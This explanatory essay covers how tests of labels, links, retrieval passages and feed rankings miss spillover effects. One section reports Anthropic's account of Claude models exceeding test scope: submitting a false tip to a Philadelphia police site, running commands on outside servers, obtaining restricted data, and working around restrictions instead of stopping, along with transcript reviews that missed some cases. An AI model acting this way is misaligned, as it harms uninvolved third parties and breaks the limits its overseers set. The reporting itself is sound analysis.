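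In this example, labels reduce total belief only if they cover more than a quarter of the false posts. Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold at about a third, which matches their sharing results, but their accuracy ratings give a threshold between 21% and 26%. Strictly, the threshold applies to the share of views of false posts that come with a label. If views follow the same pattern as replies, most people who saw the noted posts in the reply study saw them before the note appeared.

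However, half the false headlines had warnings in the first experiment and three quarters in the second, and in both, the warnings reduced total belief or sharing. The claim that sparse labels backfire depends on the assumption that the implied truth effect stays just as strong when labels are rarer than in these experiments.

The model gives a reason to doubt this, because a reader who knows how much gets checked can't end up believing false headlines more on average. With p at 0.5 and a fifth of headlines checked, that reader gives no credence to the fifth of false headlines that carry warnings and 56% credence to the rest. The average is 44%, down from the original 50%. If the reader still thinks a fifth are checked but the real share is 5%, the average is 53%. In the model, labels backfire only when people greatly overestimate how much gets checked. Pennycook and colleagues told participants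 in the second experiment that fact-checkers had looked at 75% of the headlines, and people scrolling through a feed may assume far less.

### Later evidence on implied truth

Another team ran a similar experiment on 2,994 people in May 2017, with tags on four of six false headlines. Belief in the untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 or 0.04 points on a four-point scale, depending on the wording of the tags, compared with about 0.03 in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment. But the May 2017 experiment was too small to distinguish such changes from zero, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the effect. It did find that a general warning about misleading articles also lowered belief in true headlines, by 0.12 points, at least as much as it lowered belief in false ones.

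Later studies have mostly tested labels under conditions where implied truth would be hard to detect. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, but a high proportion of the false posts in these experiments were labelled. In the experiment reported in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, every misleading post had a flag or note, so there were no unlabelled falsehoods to study. Its authors call for tests that vary the proportion labelled. Those tests should include very low proportions and measure how much of the content participants think has been checked.

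People draw conclusions that go beyond a label's text. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that an "AI-generated" label made people trust true headlines less, because they assumed AI had written the whole article without supervision. This makes it more plausible that people also draw conclusions from a missing label, though it doesn't show how often they do.

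*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tested labels that rated news sources, not individual posts, in people's real feeds and search results. Because the researchers randomised people, the results include any effect on unlabelled items those people saw. After three weeks, the researchers detected no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sources, and could rule out even small effects on belief in widespread false claims about Covid-19 and Black Lives Matter. Labels on individual posts might work differently, but in this setting neither the benefit of labelling nor any implied truth effect was large enough to change what people believed overall.

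## Documents, hyperlinks and pages used by language models

Comments and labels appear with their post, but a hyperlink takes the reader to another page, so an editor who judges a link by what it does for their own page may miss most of its effect. Language models that look up documents before answering raise a related problem, because one document can make another more or less useful. Models that act on websites can also affect the people who run those sites.

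### What one link does for a Wikipedia article

In *Orphan Articles*, Arora, West and Gerlach (2023) studied Wikipedia articles that no other article in the same language links to. Readers can find these "orphans" through a search engine but not by following links from other articles. Such links account for about 38% of Wikipedia's page views. In November 2022, 8.8 million of Wikipedia's 60 million articles were orphans. The share was 5% in English and 78% in Egyptian Arabic.

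Orphans, the Wikipedia articles that no other article links to, get fewer views than other articles, but they also tend to be worse articles, so the missing links may not be the reason. Arora and colleagues therefore compared the same article in two languages. Both versions were orphans in October 2022, and in November an editor linked to one of them while the other stayed an orphan. They found 36,707 such pairs across 192 language editions and compared page views in the three months before and after.

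The study uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in views of an article's unlinked version from the change in views of its linked version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Norwegian article about a volcano goes from 100 views a month to 110 after it gets a link, while the Danish version, which still has no links to it, goes from 100 to 103. News about the volcano could explain a 3% rise in both. The remaining rise of about 7% (110/103) is the estimated effect of the link.

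The estimated gain across all the pairs was 6.5%. This is roughly the effect of a single link, because four in five of the newly linked articles got exactly one. The gain was 7.8% immediately after the change, and some of it lasted for the whole three months.

Results varied a lot around the average. Of the 120 editions with at least 30 newly linked articles, views clearly rose in 25, clearly fell in 8 and did neither in 87. If links had no effect in any edition, chance alone would produce about three clear rises and three clear falls. There are far too many rises to be explained by chance, and the eight falls also look like more than noise.

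Cause and effect could run the other way, since an article whose subject is in the news attracts readers and may also attract an editor who links to it. Two results make this unlikely to be the main explanation. The increase was detectable only among readers who arrived from another Wikipedia page, whereas a news story should also bring people from search engines. Arora and colleagues also examined 12,560 articles that lost their incoming links while the same article in another language kept some. Views of those articles fell by 13%, and it's hard to see why falling readership would lead an editor to remove a link.

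### Where the extra readers come from

Arora and colleagues leave open whether the extra views are new or come at the expense of other articles, because their comparison leaves out the articles that would lose readers. They compare against the Danish version of the volcano article, which loses nothing if the new link draws readers away from other Norwegian articles. Competition therefore doesn't inflate the estimate as it might in a test that compared two Norwegian articles.

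Suppose 1,000 people read an article about a mountain range, and an editor adds a link to the volcano's page. Twenty readers follow the link. Without the link, 12 of them would have followed a different one in the same article, and the other 8 would have stopped reading.

| Pages counted | Change in page views |
|---|---|
| The mountain article, which the editor changed | 0 |
| The volcano article | +20 |
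| Other articles linked from the mountain article | −12 |
| Wikipedia as a whole | +8 |

Someone who looked only at the mountain article would conclude that the link did nothing, while someone promoting the volcano article would report a gain two and a half times as large as Wikipedia's. A site that judged each page by how long people stayed on it might remove the link, because 20 readers now leave that page sooner. Page views also can't show whether the 12 readers who switched ended up with a better article.

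The same uncertainty affects any plan to add many links. Arora and colleagues built a tool that suggests links to orphans based on which articles link to the same subject in other languages. It has at least one suggestion for 5.5 million orphans. Editors link to about 35,000 orphans a month, so they would need about 13 years to work through those 5.5 million. If they did it in one year, the new links would compete for the same readers, and the average gain could be well below 6.5%. Links suggested by a tool might also attract fewer clicks than the links in the study, which editors chose themselves.

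Other natural experiments found attention passing along links. Arora and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhu, Walker and Muchnik of organised campaigns to improve Wikipedia articles. Articles that the improved ones newly linked to gained views, although they were in neither the treatment group nor the control group. Counting views only for the edited articles would miss this benefit. If some of the linked articles had been in the control group, their extra views would have made the campaign look less effective than it was.

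Links between websites are harder to study. In *WikiReddit*, Gildersleve, Beers and colleagues (2025) collected about 12.2 million links to Wikipedia from public Reddit posts and comments between 2020 and 2023. An article's views tended to rise on the day someone linked to it on Reddit and stayed somewhat higher for a week. Edits showed a much weaker relationship. These are only associations, because an event such as an earthquake would send people to both sites even without a link. They also cite a 2018 study by Vincent, Johnson and Hecht, which found that other sites profit from Wikipedia's content without bringing it more readers or editors.

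About 95% of the links in the Reddit data were in comments, so a ranking system that ignores the comments under a post also ignores most of the links that might send people to Wikipedia.

### Why the most relevant passages can make a poor set

Many systems built on language models look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The system divides its documents into passages, searches for those that match the question and puts a few into the model's prompt. The model then uses them to write an answer.

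The search usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts about similar things get similar lists. *The Distracting Effect* (2025), a study of passages that mislead models, used lists of 768 numbers to search a copy of Wikipedia. A second model, called a re-ranker, may then compare the question with each promising passage more carefully. Both steps typically score one passage at a time, and the system keeps the few highest-scoring passages.

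But the model reads all the chosen passages together. Let V(S) be the chance that it answers correctly after reading a set of passages S. Adding a passage d changes that chance by

V(S ∪ {d}) − V(S)

This difference depends on what is already in S. A passage that repeats another may add nothing, and one that contradicts a correct passage can make the answer worse.

Suppose somebody asks how old an architect was when a certain bridge opened. A search finds four passages, with these invented relevance scores:

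| Passage | Relevance | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | The bridge opened in 1932 |
| 2 | 0.90 | A copy of passage 1 on another site |
| 3 | 0.84 | A different bridge with the same name opened in 1956 |
| 4 | 0.61 | The architect was born in 1884 |

The model needs both the birth year and the opening year. Assume that it can recall the birth year from its training 20% of the time and the opening year 10% of the time. It trusts any date it reads, and if the passages give two opening years, it picks one at random. Its chances of answering correctly are then:

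| Passages in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 20% |
| 1 and 3 | 10% |
| 1 and 4 | 100% |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 50% |

The two most relevant passages give the right answer a fifth of the time, while the first and fourth always do.

A better score for each passage wouldn't fix this. If the system replaced relevance with how often the model answers correctly after reading only that passage, passages 1 and 2 would score 20% each. Passage 4 would score only 10%, because the model would have to recall the opening year. The system would still choose passages 1 and 2, even though every score is correct.

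Rules against repetition can also reduce accuracy. X's feed gives up some score for variety. A similar rule here would drop passage 2 as a copy, but it would probably then choose passage 3, which lowers accuracy from 20% to 10%. Retrieving more passages would bring in passage 4, but also the wrong date from passage 3.

Testing whole sets would find the best pair in this example. With more passages, the number of sets would soon be too large to test, as it is with whole screens of posts. A system in actual use also has no correct answer to check the sets against.

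#### Experiments with distracting passages

*The Distracting Effect* covered only questions for which the search had found at least one relevant passage. Some of its distracting passages came from searches, and Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others using four methods. Highly distracting passages could make answers worse even when the prompt included a relevant passage. Combining several ways of finding or writing distractors worked better than using any one method.

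The study scores each passage separately for how distracting it is. A search system could subtract a similar score from a passage's relevance, which might keep out passage 3 in the bridge example. This wouldn't identify passage 2 as a copy, because that requires comparing it with other passages.

*A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests ways of assessing passages before the model answers. For each question, the researchers collected up to five passages from web searches and Wikipedia, then added five unhelpful ones. In one version, a model wrote the added passages to sound authoritative while supporting a plausible wrong answer. In the other, the researchers drew them at random from material for other questions. Comparing the two versions can separate the harm done by false evidence from the harm done by irrelevant passages.

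Every method in the test keeps five passages, which limits how well any of them can do. Each pool contains six to ten passages, including the five added ones. A perfect method can reject all five added passages from a pool of ten, but it must keep four of them from a pool of six, which has only one original passage. The average pool has 9.33 passages, so even a perfect method would keep an average of 0.67 unhelpful added passages per question. How many passages to keep is a decision about the whole set, and it can matter as much as how the passages are ranked.

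The researchers also used a test called RAMDocs, which accepts a model's reply only if it includes every correct answer and none of the listed wrong ones. Five copies of one correct passage would fail if the question had two correct answers. A set of passages covering every correct answer would also fail if the model's reply included a wrong answer from one false passage.

These experiments used some fairly weak models. Mistral-7B generated the answers in the 2026 study, and Llama-3.1-8B was one of the models used to measure distraction in the 2025 study. A leading model from late 2026 would be more likely to detect that passage 3 is about a different bridge. But if the prompt contains two copies of the opening date and no birth year, even an excellent model has to recall the birth year from its training or search again.

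### When a test reaches somebody else's website

A model that only reads a page normally leaves it unchanged. An agent is a model that can also act, for example by filling in forms or running software. Companies test agents by giving them tasks and scoring whether they succeed. If an agent uses the live internet during a test, it can affect the owners of real websites, who have no part in the test and whose losses aren't counted in the score.

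In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several cases in which its Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that normally required a fee or special access, or exceeded limits on one of their own web tools. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

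In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked, as a test, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip saying that it might have information, though it had none. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

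Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the test's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms in general. Anthropic thinks the model was just producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, but the police would have received the same false tip if the model had meant to mislead them.

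Most of the other cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, where Claude can't finish a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A score based only on finished tasks favours this. An agent that finishes 62% of its tasks but does something unwanted on a stranger's website in 1% of runs would score higher than one that finishes 60% and never does. Anthropic runs a single test task hundreds or thousands of times, and at a 1% rate, 1,000 runs would produce about ten unwanted actions.

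The rate can be much higher in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so this 21% rate is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

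#### How Anthropic found the cases

The test scores did not indicate a problem, and Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run. Park (2026) writes in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of the October report, that this review began in July with hacking tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic later extended the review to tests with intentional internet access and to less serious incidents.

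Searches like this can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan overlooked a group of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using automatic checks to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious as those four.

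The false tip went unnoticed for 72 days, until September 28, according to TechCrunch reporting that Bot Mutiny cites. In early October, Anthropic told the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The people affected had little chance of finding it sooner, because a false tip from a model looks like any other false tip.

#### What changed in the tests

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has moved some public tests offline and stopped running others. It has also built software that, in the company's tests, blocked every case described in the report. Fortune reports that Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models.

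Park explains that it's hard to imitate a search for obscure information offline. Companies also normally run public web-search tests online, so a company that runs them offline can't fairly compare its results with those of its competitors. Anthropic also thinks that clearer instructions about which sites and actions were allowed might have prevented some of the failures. But it notes that people give agents vague tasks every day, so a model that behaves well only when the instructions are complete would still cause trouble in ordinary use.

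## Choosing what to randomise

Reviewing transcripts, as Anthropic did, can reveal effects that a score leaves out. Measuring the size of those effects requires an experiment, and the experimenter first has to decide whether to randomise readers, posts, pairings of one reader with one post, or whole groups of posts. A post's effect on its comments can be measured in some of these designs but cancels out in others.

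### One comment box, several experiments

Facebook can show a post with its comments open, or collapse them so that people must click to see them. In *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments*, Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein (2014) use this feature to show how much depends on the unit of randomisation, the thing that each coin toss assigns. Suppose Facebook collapses the comments in 5% of cases. It can pick the 5% in different ways:

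| Coin toss for each | Who sees collapsed comments | What the test compares |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer | 5% of people, on every post | People's whole experience of the site, including how many posts they read |
| Post | Everyone who sees one of the chosen 5% of posts | Posts whose threads grew under different conditions |
| Viewer–post pair | Each person, on about 5% of posts | One person's response to one post, with the same thread either way |

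People comment more when the comment box is open. If it is open rather than collapsed for everyone who sees a post, the thread fills up faster and later viewers find more to answer. Bakshy and colleagues warn that randomising by post can produce this kind of herding.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of viewers with an open box and 1% of those with a collapsed one write a comment unprompted. Each comment then prompts half a further comment, on average, from later viewers, whichever box they have. As in the loop between ranking and comments, this doubles the original number. With half the cases collapsed, the two designs give:

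| Comments per 1,000 viewers | Open | Collapsed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each post | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Coin toss for each viewer–post pair | 35 | 25 | 10 |

When Facebook randomises pairs, people with open comment boxes and people with collapsed ones share one thread. A thousand viewers write 15 unprompted comments, which prompt 15 more. The two groups write equal numbers of the prompted comments, so this herding doesn't change the difference between their comment counts.

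Both answers are correct. Collapsing the box for one person reduces comments by 10 per 1,000 views, and collapsing it for everybody reduces them by 20. A platform choosing a default for all its users needs the second number, which the pair design would underestimate by half.

Randomising viewers doesn't solve the problem either. If 5% of people see every box collapsed, the test can show whether they scroll further or lose interest in commenting, but they still read threads written mostly by the other 95%.

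Bakshy and colleagues also describe a Facebook experiment that gave each author a random probability of having the comments collapsed for any given viewer. It was designed to find out whether people who get less feedback use the site less. (The next section returns to tests on creators.)

### Best comments or newest comments

In *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square*, Berry and Taylor (2017) randomised viewer–post pairs to test comment ranking on large public Facebook Pages. From June 27 to August 1, 2016, a viewer opening a post saw its comments ordered either by social feedback, such as likes, or with the newest first. Viewers could switch the order from a menu, so the test changed only the default.

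The test covered 45.4 million viewer-post pairs, involving 25.9 million viewers and 6.7 million posts. The average viewer had fewer than two posts in the test, and the average post had about seven viewers in it. Each pair had a small chance of being included, so most of a post's audience was outside the test.

Berry and Taylor give three reasons for this choice. First, it changed little for any one person, because only a few of the posts they saw would be in the test. Second, it prevented spillover within a viewer. If Facebook changed the order of comments on every post a person read, one good discussion could raise their expectations of the next. Third, it avoided what they call inventory effects. If everyone who saw a post had the same ordering, that ordering would also influence which comments people wrote. The two methods would then be sorting different comments, and the test couldn't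 tell whether an improvement came from the ranking or from the comments themselves.

To measure quality, 23 professional raters scored a sample of 100,000 comments from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that a comment added something to the conversation. Berry and Taylor trained a model on the comments whose raters agreed, then used it to predict from the text alone whether a comment would score 3 or more.

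Ordering by social feedback raised the average predicted quality of the top comments people saw from 0.20 to 0.45. Some of this gain was easy to get, because people often write comments that just name a friend to alert them to a post. Few strangers like these comments, so the social ranking moved them down.

Viewers also liked more comments when they saw the social ranking. They didn't write significantly more comments, but the ones they wrote were 50% more likely to count as good.

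The comments could have improved because better writers joined in, or because the same people wrote better ones. To check, Berry and Taylor looked at viewers who had written at least 10 comments on public Pages in the two weeks before the test. Quality rose among both good and poor commenters, while the number of comments hardly changed in any group. This suggests that people adjust to the standard they see. The most skilled commenters also wrote comments more similar to the ones above them, perhaps because they were engaging with what others had said.

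The main weakness is the measure of quality. A model given only the text can detect a thoughtful style, but it may score a well-written falsehood highly. Averaging the quality of individual comments also leaves out features of the whole discussion, such as whether it includes more than one point of view.

### What happens when the pool changes

Holding the pool of comments fixed allows a fair comparison of two ranking methods, but it also removes an effect of launching one of them. Viewers in the test wrote better comments, but added them to threads written mostly by people outside it. After a launch, everyone would write better comments, so the ranking would have more good ones to choose from.

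A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of good comments among those people see, and r the share among those they write:

r = 0.12 + 0.4s

Suppose that people see a fair sample of the pool under newest-first ordering. If 20% of what they see is good, 20% of what they write is good, and the pool doesn't change. Suppose also that social ranking raises the good share of what they see to 25 points above the pool's share. In a pair test the pool stays at 20%, so people see 45% and write 30%, which matches Berry and Taylor's 50% improvement. After a launch, the pool itself rises to 30%, so people see 55% and write 34%, and the pool keeps rising until it settles at about 37%. The pair test therefore shows a gain of 10 points, while the gain after launch is about 17.

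The constants are invented, and the real effect could go the other way. Comments that get early likes stay at the top, where they collect more likes, and a better comment that arrives late may never be seen. Berry and Taylor suspect this is why quality stopped improving under the social ranking once threads passed 1,000 comments. If every viewer had that ranking, likes might become even more concentrated. The pair test can't show which force would be stronger, because the likes it used for ranking also came mostly from people outside the test.

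Randomising by post would give each ordering its own pool of comments. But people who comment on one post from a Page often comment on the next, and may carry their habits with them. Randomising whole Pages, or groups of Pages with overlapping audiences, might be better.

### Randomising whole clusters

Cluster randomisation groups units that affect each other and randomly assigns each group as a whole to treatment or control. Treated units then have mostly treated neighbours, as they would after a launch, and untreated units have mostly untreated ones.

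The preview-image example from earlier shows how far this helps. A larger image adds 2 to a post's value, and having larger images on all the linked posts subtracts 3, so a full launch loses 1. Let c be the share of a post's links that stay inside its own cluster. With half the clusters treated, a treated post has on average c + (1 − c)/2 of its linked posts treated, and an untreated post has (1 − c)/2. The difference is c, so the test estimates

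2 − 3c

If each post is randomised separately, c is close to zero and the estimate is the misleading gain of 2. If the clusters are perfectly separate, c is 1 and the estimate is the true loss of 1. The estimate has the right sign only if more than two thirds of the links stay inside clusters.

Real networks are hard to divide that cleanly. In *Detecting Network Effects*, Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues divided LinkedIn's network of hundreds of millions of users into clusters of nearly equal size. With 1,000 clusters, 36% of connections were between users in the same cluster, but with 10,000 clusters only 21% were. If links between posts stayed within clusters at the same rates, the preview-image test would still show a gain, of 0.93 at the 36% rate and 1.37 at the 21% rate.

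Larger clusters reduce this bias, but they also leave fewer units to randomise. People in a cluster tend to resemble one another, so a thousand users in ten clusters can provide little more information than ten independent observations. One unusually active cluster can change the result, depending on whether it is assigned to treatment or control.

Saveski and colleagues tested for interference by running both kinds of randomisation at once. They randomly assigned some clusters to an ordinary test, which randomised each user separately, and others to a test that randomised whole clusters. Without interference, both tests should find the same effect on average, so a clear difference between them is evidence of interference. The method doesn't require a theory of how users affect each other.

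Saveski and colleagues tried this on two changes to LinkedIn's feed ranking in 2016, counting the sessions in which people engaged with their feed. In the first experiment, each test included 10% of users. The standard deviation of the cluster estimate was 8.7 times that of the individual estimate, so the cluster test was about as precise as an individual test with one seventy-fifth as many users. Subtracting each user's activity before the experiment reduced the ratio to about 5, but they still couldn't detect any interference.

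In the second experiment, the estimated effect was 2.6 times as large in the cluster test as in the individual test. This is plausible because people who engage more give their connections more to read. But the evidence is weak. Saveski and colleagues report a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual threshold, and only after the same adjustment for earlier activity. The standard deviation printed in the same column would give a p-value of about 0.57, so either one of the figures is wrong or they use different scales.

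#### Clustering posts through their readers

LinkedIn's users have direct connections that an algorithm can cluster, but posts usually affect one another only through the people who read them. *Cluster Randomized Designs for One-Sided Bipartite Experiments* (Brennan, Mirrokni and Pouget-Abadie, 2022) studies networks with indirect links of this kind, such as those between buyers who compete for the same goods.

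Brennan and colleagues connect posts directly, according to how much their audiences overlap, and cluster the resulting network. A more obvious approach is to put posts and readers in one network and cut as few of the links between them as possible, but this can separate posts that affect each other through a shared reader. If the algorithm has placed that reader in a third group, keeping the two posts together doesn't reduce the number of links cut.

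They keep the clusters equal in size and focus on reducing bias. A platform can estimate the variance of a design from old data, by pretending to run the test in a period when nothing changed. It can't estimate the bias this way, because nobody in the old data received the treatment. How many clusters to use, and so how much variance to accept for less bias, remains an open problem.

### Treating posts and measuring readers

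Suppose a platform hides the worst replies under some posts. The change applies to posts, but the people who might benefit are readers, who each see many posts. An experiment that treats one kind of unit and measures another is called a bipartite experiment. The earlier study of power plants and the health of nearby towns had the same structure.

Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues (2021) work out the statistics in *Design and Analysis of Bipartite Experiments under a Linear Exposure-Response Model*. The treated units here are posts and the outcome units are readers. Each reader i has a weight w_ij for each post j, which describes how much that post matters to them. A platform might set the weights from past reading time. They can't be negative, and each reader's weights add up to 1. The reader's exposure is the weighted share of their posts that got the treatment:

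x_i = Σ w_ij z_j

As before, z_j is 1 for a treated post and 0 for an untreated one. This is an exposure mapping that reduces all the treatments to one number between 0 and 1. The linear response model then assumes that

Y_i = α_i + β_i x_i

where Y_i is the reader's outcome, α_i is what it would be with no posts treated, and β_i is the change from treating all of them. Every reader can have a different α and β. The total effect of a launch is the average of the β values.

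Take a reader with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three posts, of which the first and third are treated. Their exposure is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7

If α is 10 and β is 2, their outcome is 11.4. It would have been 10 with no posts treated and 12 with all three treated. The experimenter sees only the 11.4 and the 0.7, which fit infinitely many pairs of α and β.

Harshaw and colleagues get round this by averaging over readers:

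τ̂ = (1/n) Σ Y_i (x_i − E[x_i]) / Var(x_i)

E[x_i] and Var(x_i) are the mean and variance that reader i's exposure would have over repeated runs. The experimenter can calculate both before the test starts. If a fair coin decides each post's treatment, this reader's mean exposure is 0.5 and the variance is 0.095. Their term in the sum is 11.4 × 0.2 / 0.095, or 24. If only the second post had been treated, the term would have been about −22. Both numbers are very poor estimates of 2, but the term's average over all eight possible assignments is exactly 2. With enough readers whose exposures vary fairly independently, the errors largely cancel.

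This design handles the comment pool better than the pair design. All readers of a treated post see the same treated thread, so if hiding nasty replies leads people to write kinder ones, the test includes that benefit. It still leaves out some spillovers. A reader who has spent a pleasant hour among treated posts may write a kinder comment under an untreated one, and the model doesn't count that comment as extra exposure for its other readers.

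#### Where the linear model struggles

The response may not follow a straight line as more items are treated. If one vicious thread is enough to ruin someone's evening, hiding half of them may do almost nothing, while hiding all of them helps a lot. Harshaw and colleagues show that in such cases their method estimates the best straight-line approximation to the average response, which could be far from the effect of a launch.

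If each post in a feed gets its own coin toss, readers also end up with very similar exposures. Someone who reads 100 posts with equal weights will nearly always have an exposure between 0.4 and 0.6. The experimenter then has to estimate the effect of raising exposure from 0 to 1 using readers who are nearly all close to 0.5. Harshaw and colleagues propose clustering posts to spread the exposures out, while keeping different readers' exposures from rising and falling together.

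Their proof that the estimate converges to the true value also requires a sparse network, in which the following ratio shrinks towards zero as the experiment grows: the largest number of readers any post has, times the cube of the largest number of posts any reader sees, divided by the total number of readers. For a feed with a million readers and maximums of 100 posts per reader and 1,000 readers per post, the ratio is 1,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still work on such a feed, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

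### When only some posts take part

Platforms rarely put every post into one test. Some posts can't receive the treatment, such as those with comments turned off. *Estimating Total Effects in Bipartite Experiments with Spillovers and Partial Eligibility* (Tan, Bayati and colleagues, 2025) defines two effects for this situation. The primary total effect is how treating all eligible units changes outcomes that come through those units, and the secondary total effect is how it changes outcomes that come through the ineligible units.

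Their example is a ride-hailing app that displays economy cars more prominently. Luxury cars can't get the new display, but they may lose passengers to the economy cars, or gain some who dislike feeling pushed towards the cheap option. Similarly, hiding nasty replies on eligible posts could take reading time away from posts without comments.

Tan and colleagues use machine learning to model how outcomes change with exposure, then predict outcomes under full treatment and under none. In simulations, a simple comparison that ignored spillovers underestimated the primary effect by about 15% to 20%, while their best method came within 0.5% of it. The secondary effect, which an ordinary analysis would treat as zero, was about 17% as large as the primary one.

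They also reanalysed two real experiments, each with 7,000 to 8,000 eligible units. In one, the measure used to decide whether to launch changed from a statistically insignificant loss to a significant gain. The true effect is unknown, so this shows that the method can change a decision, but not that the new decision is right. For another measure, economic reasoning implied which way spillovers would bias the simple comparison, and the correction was in the expected direction in both experiments. With only two experiments, that would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

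The method assumes that the treatment doesn't change who interacts with what. This is a problem for a feed because, if hiding replies changes how people react to a post, the ranking system may show the post to different people, and weights based on past reading will be out of date.

A platform may also keep eligible posts out of a test at random, to limit risk or leave room for other tests. Kurennoy (2026), in *EARL*, shows that deleting those posts from the data shrinks the estimate. Suppose 20% of posts take part and a full launch would improve readers' outcomes by 2. An analysis of only the participating posts counts a reader as fully exposed when all the participating posts they read are treated, although these are on average only a fifth of what they read. Under the linear model, the estimate is then 0.4.

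Kurennoy's correction accounts for every reader's full set of posts. It gives more weight to readers with more participating posts and scales up the result to reflect the share that took part. It works even if the other posts are in different tests, provided that their effects simply add to the outcome. In simulations based on Amazon reviews and film ratings, it reduced the error by up to a factor of six compared with the best existing method. But when very few posts took part, the uncorrected estimate sometimes had the smaller total error, because it varied less from run to run.

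### Which part of a conversation the test assigns

These methods treat readers of a comment thread as passive, but readers can reply, and their replies affect what they see next. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) addresses this problem, focusing on experiments where people talk to chatbots.

In their example, researchers randomly assign people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot and then ask them about democratic institutions. A therapist assigned to the uncivil chatbot calms the exchange down, while an internet troll insults the chatbot and makes the exchange much nastier. Their personalities lead to different conversations despite the same assignment, and may also affect their views of democracy. If the researchers compare people who had hostile conversations with people who had civil ones, they bring back the confounding that randomisation was supposed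 to remove.

Fresh and Shin therefore separate several things that people might mean by the effect of a conversation. They set comment sections aside because those involve many people and branching discussions, but the distinctions carry over fairly well:

| What the researcher wants the effect of | In a chatbot experiment | Nearest equivalent under a post | Does random assignment reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
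| Opening message | The chatbot's first message | A comment pinned at the top | Yes, if the opening is randomised |
| Policy | The rules that govern the chatbot's replies | The rules for ordering or hiding comments | Yes, if the policy is randomised and stays stable |
| One later message | A reply in mid-conversation | A comment in a growing thread | Only if the coin toss happens at that point |
| Realised exchange | The whole conversation that took place | The thread as it turned out | Not usually |

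Matias randomised an opening message, a pinned request for fact-checks on Reddit. The experiment measured the message's effect on an article's rank but didn't isolate the effect of the fact-checks that people went on to write. Berry and Taylor randomised a policy. Donati and Song came closest to assigning a whole exchange, since they chose the two visible comments and hid every new one from other viewers, but this required them to stop the thread from growing.

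Even for a randomised policy, Fresh and Shin require that one person's conversation doesn't change the policy another person gets. A chatbot that learns from its users breaks this rule. So does a comment ranking that responds to likes, if people in different groups of a test can like the same comments.

Knowing the effect of a message also doesn't tell researchers which of its features mattered. An uncivil message may also be more emotional or sound less expert than a civil one, and any of these differences could affect the reader. Randomising the messages doesn't separate their effects. Researchers have to write messages that differ in only one respect, or measure the other differences and account for them.

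To study the effect of a later message in a conversation, Fresh and Shin suggest waiting until the exchange reaches a certain point and then randomly choosing what the chatbot writes next. Similarly, when a hostile reply arrives in a thread that has been civil so far, a platform could randomly choose whether to publish it at once or hold it back for an hour. The two sets of threads would have similar histories up to that moment, so differences in what people wrote during the hour would show the effect of the reply. The result would apply only to threads that had been civil until then, because the same reply might make little difference in a thread already full of insults.

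## When treated and untreated items compete for the same viewers

Platforms often test a change on half of their items and use the other half for comparison. When the two halves compete for space in the same feeds, a boost to the treated items takes viewers away from the untreated ones, so the comparison overstates the effect of the change.

Suppose two groups of videos compete for ten slots and normally win five each. A platform boosts one group, which then wins seven slots, leaving three for the other. The treated group now has four more slots than the untreated group, although it gained only two. Comparing the groups counts those two slots twice, once as a gain for the treated group and once as a loss for the untreated group. If the platform boosted every video, each group would win five slots again.

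This competition bias can also hide a loss, as it did with the larger preview images that gained 2 in a test and lost 1 at launch. Suppose five of the ten slots belong to keen viewers, whose response to a video is worth 1.5, and five to casual viewers, whose response is worth 0.5. A new algorithm matches videos to viewers slightly less well, so every response is worth 10% less. But it boosts videos most for keen viewers, and in the test the treated videos win four keen slots and three casual ones.

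| | Slots | Total value | Value per slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated videos in the test | 7 | 6.75 | 0.96 |
| Untreated videos in the test | 3 | 2.50 | 0.83 |
| New algorithm for every video | 10 | 9.00 | 0.90 |
| Old algorithm for every video | 10 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

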